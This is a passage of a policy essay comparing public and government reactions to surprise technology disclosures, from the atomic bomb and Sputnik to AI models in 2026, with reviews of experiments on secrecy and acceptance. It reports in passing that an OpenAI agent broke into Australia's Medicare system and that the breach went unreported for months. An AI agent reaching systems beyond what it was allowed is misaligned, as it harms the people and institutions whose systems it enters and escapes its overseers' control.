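Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, because a law can be too weak to prevent a catastrophe and still be expensive enough to keep out small competitors. Their criticisms are not evidence that Amodei was insincere. But unlike Paul Berg and his fellow biologists in the 1970s, the heads of AI companies mostly asked governments to slow everybody down. They had a reason, since a company that stops alone may fall behind.

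### Binding acts and statements

Governments responded to these disclosures with many announcements and very few binding acts.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Status in early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord with technology executives | 29 September | Voluntary |
| US Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | Confirmed in mid-October | Legally binding demands for information |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November | Promises by those who signed |
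| Australian AI regulator and reporting duty | 10 November | Proposed, with a bill due in 2027 |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal | 23 November | Request to governments |
| Britain's Manchester Compact | 30 November | Proposed for 2027 |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that by the end of October the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes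 in how it designs its models.

Officials who wanted to act at once used an existing law, as officials in Italy had in 2023. The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it can ask whether companies misled their customers about safety. It was not created to decide whether a company should build a dangerous model.

Australia made the most detailed proposals. Before the OpenAI breach, a company whose agent broke into a computer system could decide whether to tell the government. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to the Australian parliament in October and said they would welcome a reporting law, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

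On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review he had ordered after the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The government did not publish the full review, apparently for national security reasons.

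Albanese announced all this less than seven weeks after he disclosed the breach. The government could move quickly partly because it was already preparing AI laws for 2027. On 25 September, the day after the public first heard of the incident, the Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that these laws might include mandatory reporting. As with the American education law after Sputnik, officials used a plan they already had to respond to a new problem.

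The size of Australia's response had little to do with the damage. Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. OpenAI had called the Hugging Face breach an unprecedented cyber incident, but it did not lead to comparable proposals. In Australia, the government was the victim of the breach and the last to learn of it, and it was already in a dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic over copyright.

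The international statements were less demanding. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

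Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact in a speech that the British government published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and would commit to independent checks and to disclosing risks and incidents. Britain plans to pursue the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham indicated that a British AI bill should wait for international principles, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

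### The polls and the November elections

Most Americans were uneasy about AI by the autumn. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% said they were "somewhat" or "very" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, a total that combines mild worry with real fear. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each, so the result does not depend on one pollster's wording.

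The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

None of these questions was about unreleased models or companies' secrecy. People may think AI is moving too fast because they worry about a job, a child's chatbot or an electricity bill, even if they have never heard of Hugging Face. The elections of 3 November suggest that such everyday concerns mattered most. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue and reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

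Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) is more cautious about the voters, arguing that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety rules did well, and it considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before. Such a law would still need Trump's signature.

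Both readings can be true, because politicians can respond to an issue that lost them few votes this time if they think it might lose them votes next time. Voters gave their clearest verdicts on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on them in ten states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Like the protesters against nuclear tests in the 1950s, these voters had a simple demand, but nobody could vote on what OpenAI or Anthropic was training.

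Concern became political pressure mainly over effects people could see near their homes. Pressure over unreleased models came mostly from employees, researchers, company heads and a few governments.

### Alarm or habit

Repeated disclosures might alarm people more each time, or people might come to expect such news and ignore it. The autumn polls cannot show which happened because pollsters did not ask the same question before and after each disclosure. In the closest precedent, the NSA leaks, approval of the data collection fell as the stories continued. DeLeo and colleagues argue that experience of a problem has to accumulate before the law changes, which also suggests that repetition can add to pressure.

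There are also signs that people are getting used to these disclosures. Central bankers discussed Mythos for weeks in April, but in September Schenck wrote about Argon for a consumer technology site as a coming product, and began by remarking that new AI models appear so often that it is hard to think of a quiet week. OpenAI's practice of publishing incidents in batches could also lead readers to see each one as routine, like a product recall.

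Like earlier scandals, the incidents usually involved a delay or a grievance that people could understand. Albanese was angriest about the months of silence, and OpenAI promised reporting rules only after outsiders had exposed the wiki posts. A company that reports promptly removes that source of anger, even if its models are just as dangerous. Prompt reporting is still better than concealment, but it could make governments less worried without reducing the risk.

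## Experiments on secrecy, lost choice and acceptance

Real disclosures make it hard to tell why people react as they do, because people are responding to the secrecy, the technology and the politics of the moment all at once. Experimenters can separate these influences by giving randomly assigned groups versions of the same story that differ in one detail, such as whether a decision is final, and comparing their answers.

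### When a restriction looks certain

Reactance theory predicts that people who lose a freedom will resent the restriction and value the lost freedom more. Research on rationalisation suggests that they instead talk themselves into liking the restriction, or into caring less about what they lost. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that the response depends on whether the restriction looks certain.

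In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the first group did. Those who thought it could still fail viewed them less favourably than the first group, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both effects came from students who drove often.

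In the second experiment, 258 Americans were told about a ban on using phones while driving. People who thought the ban was certain said that phoning while driving mattered less to them, and people who thought officials might reject the ban said it mattered more. It made no difference whether the chance of rejection was "quite small" or reasonable. Neither effect appeared when the story was about India, so the participants were probably not just treating certainty as a sign that the policy was good.

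If this holds for technology, people should play down their objections to something that affects them and looks irreversible, but resist it if they see even a slim chance of stopping it. Developers would then benefit from making a technology look inevitable, and opponents from showing a plausible way to stop it. But a technology disclosed after the fact is usually only partly irreversible. Nobody could undo the births that He Jiankui announced, but people could still hope to prevent similar ones. The theory predicts that people will accept what has already happened and resist what they might still prevent, so it could fit almost any reaction unless researchers specify beforehand which of these people will focus on.

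Laurin and colleagues also suggest that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise, even if they are certain to take effect, such as a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages from now on. This is a large exception, because a technology disclosed after the fact is always sudden. In *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013), people reacted favourably to a restrictive policy if nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or if they had little mental capacity to spare, so resistance seems to take some effort.

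Laurin later studied real changes as they took effect, starting with San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that 29 residents answered a survey the day before the ban began and 50 others the following week, and that the second group was more positive about the ban. The groups were small and contained different people, so this is weak evidence on its own.

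The other two studies followed the same people over time. In the second, Laurin twice surveyed 248 smokers about their smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, where Ontario banned it in 2015. Those who took the second survey after the ban began recalled doing less of their smoking in those places than they had first reported. Those who took it just before the ban did not change their answers. The third study surveyed 621 Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, attitudes to his presidency improved once he was in office, even among people who had preferred another candidate or thought he performed badly at the inauguration.

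The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that attitudes to Trump changed whether or not people had recently learned something that altered their opinion of him. This favours rationalisation over the possibility that these people found the new reality better than they expected. Laurin concludes that polls about a planned policy overestimate how much people will oppose it once it begins. This fits Pew's July 2013 finding that Americans viewed the NSA's existing programme more favourably than similar hypothetical ones.

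However, everyone in these three studies had known for weeks or months what was coming, whereas people learn of a fait accompli only after it has happened. Laurin's studies cannot show whether people would begin to rationalise it on the day they heard of it or would first need time to believe it.

### Why secret information impresses people

Secrecy can help the people who keep the secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments in which Americans treated secrecy as a sign of quality when judging information about foreign policy. A press article reposted on a discussion forum as *how secrecy can distort data* (2013) gives figures for the first two experiments.

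In the first of three experiments, 97 people read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each of four foreign politicians, then advised on whether the United States should support them. The average recommendation, on a scale of one to five, was 2.53 when the unfavourable fact was secret and 3.01 when the favourable fact was secret. In the second, 56 students read two real government papers about stopping a sale of fighter jets. The papers took opposite sides, according to the researchers' account quoted in Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted*. Students rated the National Security Council's paper at 8 out of 11 if they thought it had once been classified and 6.89 if they thought it had always been public. In the third, people thought better of others' decisions when those decisions relied on secret information.

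These studies were small, and most participants knew little about the subjects. Relying on the label was also somewhat reasonable, since governments do classify some of their best information. Still, the studies suggest that officials who cite evidence they cannot publish may get more credit than the evidence deserves. A related study, *Unnamed but Reassuring*, used two nationally representative surveys and found that messages from anonymous officials could raise support for covert action more than messages from named ones. People seem to have taken the anonymous messages as a sign that the operation would succeed.

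### When people learn that something was hidden

Trusting secret information is different from approving of secrecy. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) studied how people react when they can see that a government is withholding information. In 2014 they gave 2,524 Americans a short account of the crash of TWA Flight 800, which exploded near New York in 1996. Investigators blamed the fuel tank, but conspiracy theorists blame a US Navy missile. One group then read three official documents supporting the investigators' conclusion, another read the same documents with black boxes added, and a third read recipes. The boxes covered no text, so the first two groups read the same words.

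On a scale from one to six, belief in the conspiracy averaged 2.60 among people who read a recipe, 2.32 among those who saw unredacted documents and 2.52 among those who saw redacted ones. The redactions cancelled most of the documents' effect. The difference they made was small, about 0.15 standard deviations, but a second experiment also found it, and people inclined to believe in conspiracies were no more affected than others. A developer that publishes a heavily redacted safety report may therefore persuade fewer people than it expects, even if it had good reasons for the redactions.

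The best evidence on secrecy and success comes from three experiments in Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* (2020), each with 1,000 American adults. Participants read about a foreign crisis, such as a dictator fighting rebels, in which the US government either told the public about its intervention or kept it completely secret. They rated their approval on a seven-point scale, then learned whether the intervention had worked and rated their approval again.

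| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before people knew the outcome | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Troops, or money and weapons | −0.59 | −0.18 | +1.20 |
| 2. Some people told that the public opposed intervention | −0.58 | −0.27 | +1.21 |
| 3. Military experts agreed that secrecy would not help | −0.89 | −0.50 | +1.19 |

People disliked secrecy, but success mattered several times as much. Pointless secrecy lowered the government's ratings most. The experiments found no evidence that people minded secrecy more when the public had opposed the policy. A fourth sample of 1,000 people, who rated the government only once, after learning the outcome, cared even less about secrecy. Myrick also cites a real case, in which average support for American intervention in Panama rose from 32% before the invasion of December 1989 to 82.5% shortly after it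 succeeded.

Public acceptance of secrecy also depends on the government's reason for it. In an experiment on diplomacy, *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, people generally disliked secret talks but were more willing to accept them if the talks involved sensitive information or if secrecy made an agreement more likely. They were less tolerant of secrecy meant to avoid criticism at home.

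These experiments don't test how people react when they discover that something was kept secret. Myrick's participants learned about the secrecy at the start from a neutral description, and nobody had lied to them. In 2025, the management researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments on AI at work that come closer to testing this. People trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI for a task, and less still if somebody else exposed it. A developer could see this as a reason to disclose before a reporter does, although an employee hiding their use of a chatbot is very different from a company hiding a powerful model.

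### Having a say after the decision

A government that learns of a technology late can still consult people about it. In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published the classic experiment on whether this helps. They gave 179 undergraduates a target for a simple task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when their opinion could not change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to influence the target still thought the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did.

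Listening therefore has some value even after a decision is final, perhaps because it shows respect, but it can also increase resentment. In 1979 Robert Folger and colleagues described a "frustration effect". People who had a say and then received an unfair result could resent it more than people who had no say, if they learned that someone else also thought the result was unfair. After a national controversy, people can easily find others who share that view.

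The stakes are higher in disputes over where to put hazardous facilities. Developers have traditionally picked a site in private, told the residents and then fought their objections, a method critics call "decide, announce, defend". In 1987 the US Congress told officials to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for the country's nuclear waste. The state fought the plan for decades, and Congress stopped funding it in 2011. Sweden began in much the same way, but after protests against test drilling in the 1980s, its nuclear waste company asked for volunteers. Two northern municipalities voted against a repository in the 1990s, and the company left both. Östhammar's council accepted one in 2020, and the national government approved it in 2022.

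Consent does not fully explain the difference, because Östhammar already had a nuclear power station, so many residents knew the industry and some worked in it. In a broader 1993 study, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed people involved in 29 attempts to site waste facilities in the United States and Canada. Public participation and trust in the developer were associated with success, but respondents may have remembered the process as fairer if they liked the result.

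The Swedish municipalities also had the power to refuse, which Lind's late speakers lacked. A public that learns of a finished technology has lost the power to refuse its development. People may still have a say in whether anyone sells the technology, uses it or builds a stronger version, and the siting cases suggest that consultation on those questions works best if people can refuse.

### When the scandal is in another country

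*Innovation and Interdependence* (O'Brien-Udry and Pratt, 2024) reports an experiment modelled on a real disclosure, the He Jiankui affair, and run in July 2020 with 1,075 Americans. All participants read a short introduction to gene editing. Most then read an invented news article about scientists who had announced the birth of babies without certain genes linked to cancer. The scientists were American, British or Chinese, depending on the group.

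Participants rated four statements from 0 to 10. The American scandal lowered support for patients' access to gene therapy, support for public funding, and confidence in American scientists, each by about half a point. The Chinese scandal also lowered all three, including Americans' confidence in their own scientists. The British scandal clearly reduced support for funding, had a weaker effect on support for gene therapy, and did not affect confidence in American scientists. However, the differences between the three scandals' effects were too small to be statistically reliable. None of the scandals increased demand for stricter regulation, possibly because participants who had read about no scandal already wanted strict rules.

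This helps explain why polls taken after He's real announcement showed no collapse in support for medical gene editing. They could easily have missed a fall this small. The experiment may overstate the effect of the births themselves, because the headline of the invented article said they had provoked an outcry, and some readers may have been reacting to that. In Myrick's second experiment, just hearing that most of the public opposed an intervention lowered approval by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

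### No direct test of an AI disclosure

None of these experiments tests how people react to a sudden disclosure of advanced AI, or to learning that a company has been using a powerful model it never released. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and use their most advanced models, especially those that stay inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is a policy paper and does not measure how people would respond to such disclosures.

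A direct test would describe the same model to every participant and vary whether the developer announced it or a reporter exposed it, whether it had already done something useful or harmful, and whether anyone could still stop its use. Researchers would also need to ask separately about trust and about support for regulation, since the gene-editing scandals changed one without the other. The hardest part would be making people believe the story without deceiving them about a subject that already worries many of them.

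### From a questionnaire to a country

The evidence on certainty and resistance is the most relevant to a fait accompli, but it is among the least secure. Laurin's first experiment had about 25 people in each group and the second about 32, and some results only just reached statistical significance. In 2015 a large team repeated 100 published psychology experiments, some from the journal that published Laurin's, and only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result. On average, the effects were about half the original size. Laurin's field studies support the two experiments, but a replication by an independent team with a much larger sample would be better evidence. Nyhan's and Myrick's results are more reliable because their samples were larger and they repeated their main tests.

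Even a reliable effect may not predict what a country will do. Participants in these experiments, most of them American, read for a few minutes, usually alone, about something that would not harm them. After a real disclosure, people hear about it for months, learn what their party and their friends think, and may worry about their jobs or their children. Some of these influences could strengthen the experimental effects, and others could outweigh them.

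The experiments also measure average opinion, but backlash depends on whether some people organise. In 1946 half of Americans were not at all worried about the atomic bomb, yet a small scientists' movement and its allies had already helped defeat the War Department's bill.

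## What separates backlash from acceptance across the cases

Real disclosures cannot isolate a cause the way experiments can, but one awkward case can still weaken an explanation that sounded convincing.

The last two columns of the table show days since disclosure. For laws, the count ends on the day of passage or signature, and for the Chinese chatbot rules, on the day they took effect.

| Case and date of disclosure | Disclosed by; owner | Victims people could identify | Benefit people saw | Proposal ready | Existing institution or power | Reaction | First official act | First major new rule |
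| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb in the United States, 6 August 1945 | President; US government | Japanese civilians | End of the war | War Department bill | None for atomic energy | Approval | Truman backs the bill, 58 | Atomic Energy Act, 360 |
| Castle Bravo fallout, 16 March 1954 | Newspaper; US government | Fishermen and islanders | None for those exposed | No | UN disarmament talks | Mass protest | Nehru calls for a halt, 17 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, over 9 years |
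| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | Soviet news agency; Soviet government | None | None for Americans | For education, not space | Aeronautics committee | Interest, later alarm | Science adviser named, 34 | NASA Act, 298 |
| NSA phone records, 5 June 2013 | Newspaper, from a leak; US government | Few | Protection from terrorism | Little in public | Secret court, congressional committees | Split, later disapproval | House rejects a curb, 49 | USA Freedom Act, 727 |
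| Gene-edited babies, 26 November 2018 | Reporter; a scientist | The twins | Very little | Draft civil code | Guidelines without penalties | Condemnation | Order to stop work, 3 | Civil code, about 18 months |
| Clearview AI, 18 January 2020 | Reporter; a company | Anyone with a photograph online | Solving crimes | Illinois law in force | Privacy regulators | Complaints and lawsuits | New Jersey tells police to stop, under 7 | EU ban on scraping for face databases, over 4 years |
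| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | The developer | None at first | Help with everyday work | Draft EU AI Act | Privacy and internet regulators | Mass use, growing worry | Italian order, 120 | Chinese interim measures, 258 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | The developer | None | A free, capable model | Existing privacy law | Privacy regulators | Mass downloads, market fall | Italian inquiry, 8 | Only limits on official use, within 3 weeks |
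| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | The developer, after a leak | None | Finding software flaws | The developer's own plan | Bank supervisors, export controls | Demand for access | Meeting with banks, 0 | No law; export-control directive, 66 |
| OpenAI's Medicare breach, 24 September 2026 | Prime minister; OpenAI | None known | None | AI laws planned for 2027 | No AI regulator | Official anger | Reform proposals accepted, 47 | None yet |

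### How fast governments acted

Governments acted quickly when they already had the legal power to do so. China stopped He Jiankui's work in three days, Italy took ten days to order DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the United States issued the export-control directive 66 days after the Mythos announcement. The fastest new statute in the table, the NASA Act, took 298 days, and the USA Freedom Act took 727.

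The directive came 78 days after the leak about Mythos but only three days after Anthropic released the two models it covered, so the length of the interval depends on where the count begins. The directive applied to one company and lasted nineteen days, so it resembles the Italian orders more than the Atomic Energy Act.

Leaders who can act alone have always been able to act within weeks, while legislatures usually need most of a year. Stalin ordered his crash atomic bomb programme 14 days after Hiroshima. The figures also don't show that governments have become faster.

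Treaties are usually slow, but the 1986 explosion at the Soviet nuclear plant at Chernobyl led to two in about five months. One requires governments to give early notice of a nuclear accident, and the other covers assistance after one. Governments negotiated both through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had already existed for nearly thirty years.

### Six explanations and the cases against them

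Secrecy alone does not appear to cause backlash. The government hid the atomic bomb from nearly everyone who paid for it, yet 85% of Americans approved of its use. Concealment does seem to worsen existing grievances, as Clapper's false answer to Congress and OpenAI's delay in telling Australia probably did.

Visible victims are a better explanation, provided that the public sympathises with them. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list by the research group AI Impacts, includes the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The story came out in 1972, and Congress passed a law on research with human subjects in 1974. The NSA case is the strongest evidence against this explanation, because Congress ended the collection of phone records even though few people could show that it had hurt them. Covid, also on the list, is the opposite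 case. It killed millions of people, but the theory that it escaped from a laboratory has led to no significant policy changes, according to AI Impacts, presumably because the theory is still in dispute.

People also seem to judge a technology by whether their own side gains from it. Americans accepted their own atomic bomb but worried about a Soviet satellite, and in 2026 bankers without access to Mythos complained mainly that other banks had it. But when He Jiankui gave China a world first by creating gene-edited babies, almost nobody there defended him for long.

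Expert dissent explains only some of the cases. It did a lot of damage to He Jiankui, and in 1945 dissenting physicists helped defeat the War Department's atomic energy bill. The strongest counterexample is the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development, which some of the field's best-known researchers signed. No major laboratory stopped. Truman also overrode his scientific advisers on the hydrogen bomb. Experts had more influence when the people in charge needed them, as Congress did in 1945, but AI companies in 2023 employed many experts who had not signed the letter.

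The policy-window model implies that whoever has a proposal ready will shape the law. That fits the education act after Sputnik and the American order of June 2026, which resembled Anthropic's programme, but not the Atomic Energy Act, where the War Department had the first bill and lost. A ready proposal probably brings a law sooner without determining who wins the argument over it.

Existing legal powers explain the speed of the first response better than anything else in the table, but they don't explain whether the response works. Clearview is the clearest failure, because European regulators used existing law to fine the company but could not collect the fines.

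None of the six explains both the public's reaction and the government's, since the two often diverged. A combination of benefit and sympathy best fits the public's reaction. In 1945 and 1954 the owner was the same and the technology was closely related, but benefit and sympathy differed, and the reactions were nearly opposite. He's experiment resembles the fallout case, because it offered the twins almost nothing and put them at risk. ChatGPT was useful and had no obvious victims at first, and people used it while they worried about it.

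This explanation may be wrong, because it is based on ten cases whose outcomes were already known, and it is easy to find a pattern that way. Other differences between the cases may also explain the reactions. Japanese protesters in 1954, for example, had memories of Hiroshima that Americans in 1945 could not have had.

### Would a crisis bring agreement?

Chatham House, a British think tank, expects that only a major disruption will end the deadlock over international AI rules. In its 2026 theory, based on three crises outside AI, four factors decide whether a crisis leads to good rules. People have to see the event as a shared crisis rather than an isolated failure. Someone needs authority that others accept. Channels for turning decisions into action should already exist, and the main actors' interests have to align well enough for reforms to last.

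The think tank counts the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 as a success. All the major economies were in trouble at once, regulators understood roughly how the panic spread, and central banks and finance ministries could act without waiting for new institutions. The reforms included stricter capital requirements for banks and a new international board to watch for risks, but poorer countries had little say in them.

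The WannaCry attack of May 2017 led to narrower changes. The malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. A security researcher stopped it by registering a web address. Britain reorganised its defences, but very little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for coordinating a response. International cooperation failed during Covid, even though the pandemic was large and urgent enough to force it. Governments blamed one another, experts lost the public's trust, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

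The factors of authority and existing channels fit the cases in the table well. Bank supervisors had both and met about Mythos on the day of the announcement, whereas Australia had no AI regulator and is still drafting a law.

Interests are harder to align after a disclosure than after a disaster. Chatham House adds that agreement is most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally. Nobody gained much from frozen credit markets, but a new technology usually gives an advantage to whoever has it. The Baruch Plan addressed a clear problem in detail and had a UN commission to discuss it, but it failed because one side had the bomb and the other wanted one. Nuclear fallout was closer to a shared harm, and it led to a treaty, but only after nine years. The effect of aligned interests is also hard to test, because the best evidence that interests were aligned is often that the parties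 agreed.

Others have asked more narrowly what kind of event would make governments restrain AI rather than just respond to it. Such an event is usually called a "warning shot", though people use the term loosely. One definition quoted by AI Impacts requires a global catastrophe, whereas a "fire alarm" only has to make it common knowledge that it is time to act.

A warning shot would have to meet demanding conditions to bring about restraint. It must happen while there is still time to act. It should be vivid, sudden and unexpected, because people get used to things that worsen gradually. The public has to believe that AI caused it. A workable proposal must be available, and people must respond by wanting less AI development rather than more.

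Disclosures most often fail the last condition. Sputnik was vivid and sudden, and Americans responded by building rockets. Mythos alarmed central bankers, who then told banks to use it. A cyberattack carried out with AI would probably increase demand for AI defences in the same way. An epidemic started with AI's help might also fail the condition on cause, since investigators often cannot establish where an outbreak began, let alone which software somebody consulted.

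He Jiankui's experiment meets nearly all the conditions, and China did tighten its law. The NSA leaks fit less well, because they came out over months and showed no vivid harm, yet still ended a programme. The conditions describe a single dramatic event, so they may underestimate the effect of a long series of smaller ones, and OpenAI's incident reports have become such a series.

### Disclosures that few people remember

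The table has a serious bias toward disclosures that became famous, largely because people reacted to them. A fair test also needs disclosures that drew little response.

The US government admitted in 1980 that it was developing stealth aircraft, which are very hard to detect by radar, but it hid the first operational type, the F-117, until November 1988, five years after the plane entered service. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) reports that the Pentagon briefed only a few members of Congress, who had to persuade their colleagues to vote for funding without explaining what it was for. Even Britain did not learn of the F-117 until late 1985. The Soviets had known about the research since 1975, mostly from American trade magazines.

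The plane was a weapon built with secret funds and kept from most elected representatives, yet its disclosure led to nothing like the fight over the Atomic Energy Act. It had no known victims, it belonged to the public's own side, and eight years of official hints and press speculation had made it much less surprising. Politicians did argue about the larger, related B-2 bomber, but Westwick attributes their interest to its rising cost.

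In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at the British agency GCHQ, realised that two people could exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson worked out practical methods in 1973 and 1974, but GCHQ kept the work secret. American researchers independently published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, and public-key cryptography went on to protect most business on the internet. GCHQ revealed its part in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Historians revised the story of the invention, but hardly anyone else had a reason to care, because the public had been using the technology for years.

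Both cases are strong evidence against secrecy as an explanation for backlash. They also suggest that a disclosure provokes backlash only if it presents people with something they might lose or a decision they might still influence. A search would surely find many more such cases, though they are by nature hard to find.

### Why ten cases do not give a probability

Seven of the disclosures in the table are more than two years old, and five of those were followed by a major law or regulation within two years. That is about 70%, but seven cases are too few to estimate the chance precisely. Even if they were a random sample of independent events, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 29% to 96%. Adding two overlooked cases, stealth aircraft and public-key cryptography, lowers the rate from five in seven to five in nine, a drop of 16 percentage points.

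The cases are not a random sample, and they are not independent. The Soviet bomb shaped how Americans saw Sputnik, and officials dealing with Mythos had lived through ChatGPT. The table's ten rows are also too few to test all the possible explanations, since six yes-or-no factors can combine in 64 ways. Several entries are matters of judgement. Another author might reasonably write that Sputnik did benefit Americans, since it established the right to fly satellites over other countries.

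The literature on nuclear history has the same difficulty more acutely. Hatz notes that scholars who draw lessons from that history have acknowledged having only one case, a biased historical record and no way of knowing what would have happened otherwise. A few cases can still show that something is possible, or that a supposed rule has exceptions, but a government cannot use them to estimate how likely a backlash is next year.

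### Is the bomb the right comparison?

According to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, people have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with aliens and at least fifty other things, but the nuclear comparison has largely prevailed. In 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop advanced AI. Gibbons finds the comparison useful in one respect, as a warning about leaving enormous decisions to one person. The head of an AI company can decide to release a model that millions of people might misuse, just as an American president can order a nuclear attack alone.

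Historians tend to be more critical of analogies between AI and the Manhattan Project. The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks the analogies are comforting because everyone knows how the story ended. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) points out that people talk about the Manhattan Project far more than about Hiroshima, and argues that people underestimate how new the situation is. He also objects that the bomb's makers were not trying to get rich. Cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas halting AI development might.

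Elisabeth Röhrlich, who wrote a history of the IAEA, questions the nuclear half of the comparison in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She rejects the story that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leaders thought the spread was unstoppable, and the IAEA opened only in 1957. Eisenhower proposed it partly to draw attention away from the military uses of the atom. Governments had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, although it now looks like a fact of physics.

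*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, an older critique by Martin and Halina, has held up only in part. They observed that physicists had done the basic science before the project began, while nobody understood the principles of intelligence. They also doubted that anyone would spend as much on AI as on the bomb, which cost about $30 billion in today's money. Companies have since planned to spend many times that, and have built very capable models without settling what intelligence is. Martin and Halina accepted only one similarity, that scientists who build a powerful technology may have little control over its use, and this has held up better. The Chicago physicists found they had little control when they argued against using the bomb without a demonstration.

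Hatz replies to critics that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, shows which policies failed, and reminds people that serious officials once considered radical ones. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) is more practical and matches the analogy to the kind of AI. Rules like those for nuclear technology might suit systems that are dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. Vermeer considers genetic engineering a better model for systems that are dangerous but easy to obtain. On that view, Mythos was closer to the nuclear case in April 2026, while DeepSeek's downloadable R1 was always closer to genetic engineering.

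Most of these objections concern how to build or regulate AI. They matter less for a comparison of how people reacted to surprising news, which doesn't depend on AI resembling the atomic bomb. Tooze's point about money is the exception, because in 1945 no investors, customers or employees outside the government's own project stood to lose if Congress restricted atomic energy. A government that restricts AI now has to deal with all three, as Italy discovered within days of its order against ChatGPT.

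The historian Timothy Garton Ash is the most pessimistic. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026), he calls even the Chatham House view too optimistic. He fears that an AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima would not produce enough cooperation, because companies are competing for profit and the United States and China for power. The years after 1945 give him some support, since an arms race followed Hiroshima and the first treaty to limit nuclear testing came eighteen years later.

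## What forecasters expect from a sudden disclosure of advanced AI

AI forecasters are most concerned about a disclosure in which the public or another state learns that a developer already has AI far more advanced than anything released. The employees who talked to Axios in November 2026 described something close to this.

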